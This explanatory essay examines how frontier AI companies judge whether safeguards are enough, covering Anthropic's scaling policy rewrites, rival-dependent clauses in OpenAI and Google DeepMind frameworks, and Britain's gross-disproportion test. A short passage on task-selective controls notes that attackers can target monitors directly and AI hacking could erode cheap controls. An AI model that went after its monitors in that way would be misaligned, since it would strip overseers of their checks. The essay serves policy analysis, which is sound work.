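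In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can also spread good practice, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Companies can adopt techniques that others have published, and they compete for the same staff. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

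The evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and he runs the company that benefits from this reputation. Like other kinds of outside pressure, the mechanism works only for practices that recruits or customers know about and value. Amodei acknowledges that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and he now wants legislation as well.

Another reply is that a company can reserve its expensive safeguards for the few tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If a safeguard makes a task 100 times as expensive but applies to only 0.1% of tasks of average size, the total cost is

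0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099,

or about 10% more than before. Applied to every task, the same safeguard would be unaffordable. The saving depends on selecting the tasks accurately, because covering 1% of them would nearly double the total cost. Companies can make selection easier by routing the most dangerous steps through a few places, much as they let only a few employees make payments from the company's bank account.

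This answers much of the objection about cost, but only for safeguards that a company can apply task by task. A company can't confine a delay in training to 0.1% of the model. A model can also do damage during a task that looked routine and so didn't get the expensive safeguard. A commenter on Redwood's essay adds that attackers can target many monitors directly, so better hacking by AI models could remove much of the benefit of cheap controls.

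### How Anthropic decides that a safeguard is enough

Companies set out their own rules in safety frameworks. Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model that had crossed a danger threshold once the required safeguards were in place. If the company couldn't implement them immediately, it had to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" in the meantime.

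Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and keeps the approach of the February rewrite. It separates what Anthropic plans to do from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The usual standard it recommends for the industry is a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for ordinary chemical and biological weapons, and promises to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first version. But Anthropic says of the industry recommendations as a whole that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

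Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. The written policy therefore requires a comparison of B with C, but it gives no numbers and no rule for close cases. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company's published safety goals are not hard commitments either, although Anthropic accepts that missing them would "reflect poorly" on it.

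The value of a "strong argument" depends on the person who judges it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that a safety case no longer proves that anyone understands the risk, because people work under time pressure and AI can now write convincing documents. They propose that decision makers show in a signed-off statement that they can explain the argument, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They tried the method on a fictional robotics company but have not yet given the tests to a real decision maker.

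Anthropic also decides when it has crossed a threshold. One threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and a company can reach it by doubling its rate of progress. If a year's progress is normally equivalent to a 9-fold increase in computing, doubling the rate means the equivalent of an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in a year. The doubling must plausibly come from automated research rather than more staff or computing, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. In July Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

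*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97, very close to the threshold, from the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own. The next day, Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

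Relying on forecasts lets Anthropic prepare before the danger arrives, since measurements of progress lag behind the research that produced it. But Zinner points out that Anthropic does not name the future models in the filing or state how much acceleration it expects from them. Outsiders therefore can't check why a figure that fell just short in the summer was enough by November.

### What changes if a rival has weaker safeguards

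Anthropic gives competition as the reason for its 2026 rewrite. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, it argues, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It now makes different promises for different situations, most of which apply only once a model has crossed the threshold for automated research:

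- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk.
- If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will match or exceed their overall protection and delay until it can.
- If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a "significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay. This promise does not depend on the threshold.

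None of these promises requires a delay when a close rival has weak safeguards. A company would probably feel the most pressure to continue in that situation, which is likely to arise because the leading companies are a few months apart. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. If it justifies a decision partly by the risks that other companies already impose, it has to analyse the competition, explain the benefits of continuing and describe its efforts to warn the public. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must approve the report.

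Critics consider the change a retreat. In the LessWrong discussion *responsible scaling policy v3*, a commenter argues that the old policy stated clearly when Anthropic would pause, and that replacing an unconditional promise with a conditional one is a "massive" change. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the rewrite among his reasons for doubting the company. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had been costly for Anthropic, including strict biology filters and the delay of Mythos.

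Anthropic has since gone beyond its promises by delaying its next model, and The Straits Times reports that it had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. These decisions support Amodei's claim that Anthropic will make real sacrifices, but they don't resolve the critics' main complaint, because a company can reverse a voluntary decision at any time.

OpenAI and Google also take into account what their rivals do. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework.

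| Company | When a safeguard is sufficient | Who decides | If rivals have weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The company can keep its planned protections and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No duty to delay, but extra analysis if the decision relies on rivals' risks |
| OpenAI | It sufficiently reduces the risk of severe harm | Senior management, advised by an internal safety group | OpenAI may relax its requirements under stated conditions |
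| Google DeepMind | An internal body finds the safety case adequate | The same internal body | Google's own adoption of its protocols may depend on what others do |

OpenAI set the most specific conditions for relaxing its rules. Another developer must have released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would then confirm that the overall danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The reviews and safety cases that OpenAI has since introduced deal more with when it must decide than with how much risk it will accept.

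Google DeepMind said it was cautious because its measures would protect society only if other companies provided similar protection. It revised the framework in September 2025 and extended its safety reviews to some large internal deployments.

These clauses have a reasonable basis, because a safeguard on a model prevents less harm if the dangerous ability is already available elsewhere. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models and a safeguard costs each of them 3. If only one adopts it, most attackers switch to the other model, and the harm prevented is worth 1. If both adopt it, the harm prevented is worth 10. A company that cares about all of the harm should not adopt the safeguard alone, because the cost of 3 exceeds the benefit of 1. But if its rival has already adopted it, the company should adopt it too, because the same cost brings an additional benefit of 9.

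In a case like this, a promise to match a rival's safeguards can get both companies to adopt them. A clause that only permits weaker safeguards does nothing to bring this about, and it gives each company a reason to wait for the other. But matching requires each company to know what the other is doing. Anthropic's promises depend on "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors, which it admits it will often lack.

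Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry. They scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores measure written commitments rather than conduct, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework.

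All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Two people could read the same framework and test results and still disagree about whether the company may release its model.

### The British test of gross disproportion

Under British safety law, an employer may omit a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Court of Appeal set out this rule in 1949 in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about a miner killed when part of an unsupported underground road collapsed. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applies the same idea through the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable".

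The test deliberately favours safety more than a plain comparison of costs and benefits would, so the law may require a measure even if it costs more than its expected benefit. To apply the test with numbers, a company multiplies the expected benefit, p × B, by a disproportion factor, d, and adopts the measure if d × p × B > C.

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, has not fixed a value for d. Its guidance cites evidence from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The regulator also treats some risks as intolerable in almost any circumstances, so a company cannot use the test to justify them.

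Suppose an AI developer could spend $20 million a year on stronger monitoring. Without it, there is a 0.2% chance each year of an incident that causes $10 billion of harm, and the monitoring would halve that chance. The expected benefit is 0.001 × $10 billion, or $10 million a year. Under a plain comparison of cost and benefit, the developer would reject the monitoring because it costs twice its expected benefit. With a disproportion factor of 3, the developer must adopt it because it costs less than three times the expected benefit, or $30 million.

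The developer would not know that the yearly risk without monitoring is 0.2%. If the true figure were anywhere from 0.04% to 1%, halving it would remove between 0.02 and 0.5 percentage points. The next table covers that range and keeps the cost and the size of the loss fixed.

| Reduction in yearly risk (percentage points) | Expected benefit per year | Plain comparison | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
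|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $2 million | Reject | Reject | Borderline |
| 0.05 | $5 million | Reject | Reject | Adopt |
| 0.1 | $10 million | Reject | Adopt | Adopt |
| 0.2 | $20 million | Borderline | Adopt | Adopt |
| 0.5 | $50 million | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |

A plain comparison and a factor of 3 lead to different decisions only for estimates between about 0.07 and 0.2 points. Under either rule, the developer would reject the monitoring below that range and adopt it above. Experts' estimates could easily differ by more than the 25-fold difference between the top and bottom rows, so the estimate of risk usually matters more than the choice of rule.

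How a company handles the uncertainty can matter as much as the factor. Suppose it considers reductions of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5 points equally likely. The monitoring fails the plain comparison at the middle estimate but just passes at the average, which is about 0.207 points, worth $20.7 million. Most of that average comes from the high estimate, which a company using only its middle estimate would ignore.

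British law also deals with uncertainty by placing the burden of proof on the employer, which must show in a prosecution under the 1974 Act that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Under the same rule, a developer that couldn't rule out a reduction of 0.1 points would struggle to show that $20 million was grossly disproportionate. In 2025 Anthropic rejected a stricter reading of its policy partly because the costs would be out of proportion to the benefits, but it did not have to prove this.

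The test covers harm to everyone the business endangers, so it partly corrects for the harm that developers do not pay for. Suppose a company applied the same factor only to its own losses and bore a fifth of the $10 billion loss. Its expected benefit would be $2 million, and three times that is $6 million, far less than $20 million, so it would instead reject the monitoring.

### What AI laws require instead

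Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53, the two main laws that refer to safety frameworks, sets a test of gross disproportion. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risk through design as far as technically feasible, and to judge the remaining risk acceptable. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Under the code of practice for those models, each company defines its own criteria for accepting a risk, so the choice of threshold is largely left to the developer.

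SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A single fine would be at most a twentieth of the yearly cost of monitoring in the example. A company can reduce its legal risk by promising less, which gives it a reason to write vague commitments.

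The British test may already apply to some AI developers, because the 1974 Act covers risks that employers create for the public through their business, whatever technology they use. But Parliament wrote the Act with physical workplaces in mind, and whether it applies to a language model's safeguards appears to be untested.

Amodei's proposed legislation would take the final decision away from the company. According to Mathur, government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models, and regulators could block a release, or even internal training, if they considered the risk unacceptable. Regulators would still need a rule for what counts as unacceptable. For safeguards whose benefit can be roughly estimated, that rule could be a disproportion factor. For the rarest and worst harms, estimates may vary so much that lawmakers would do better to set a fixed minimum of protection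 and require companies to justify any exception.
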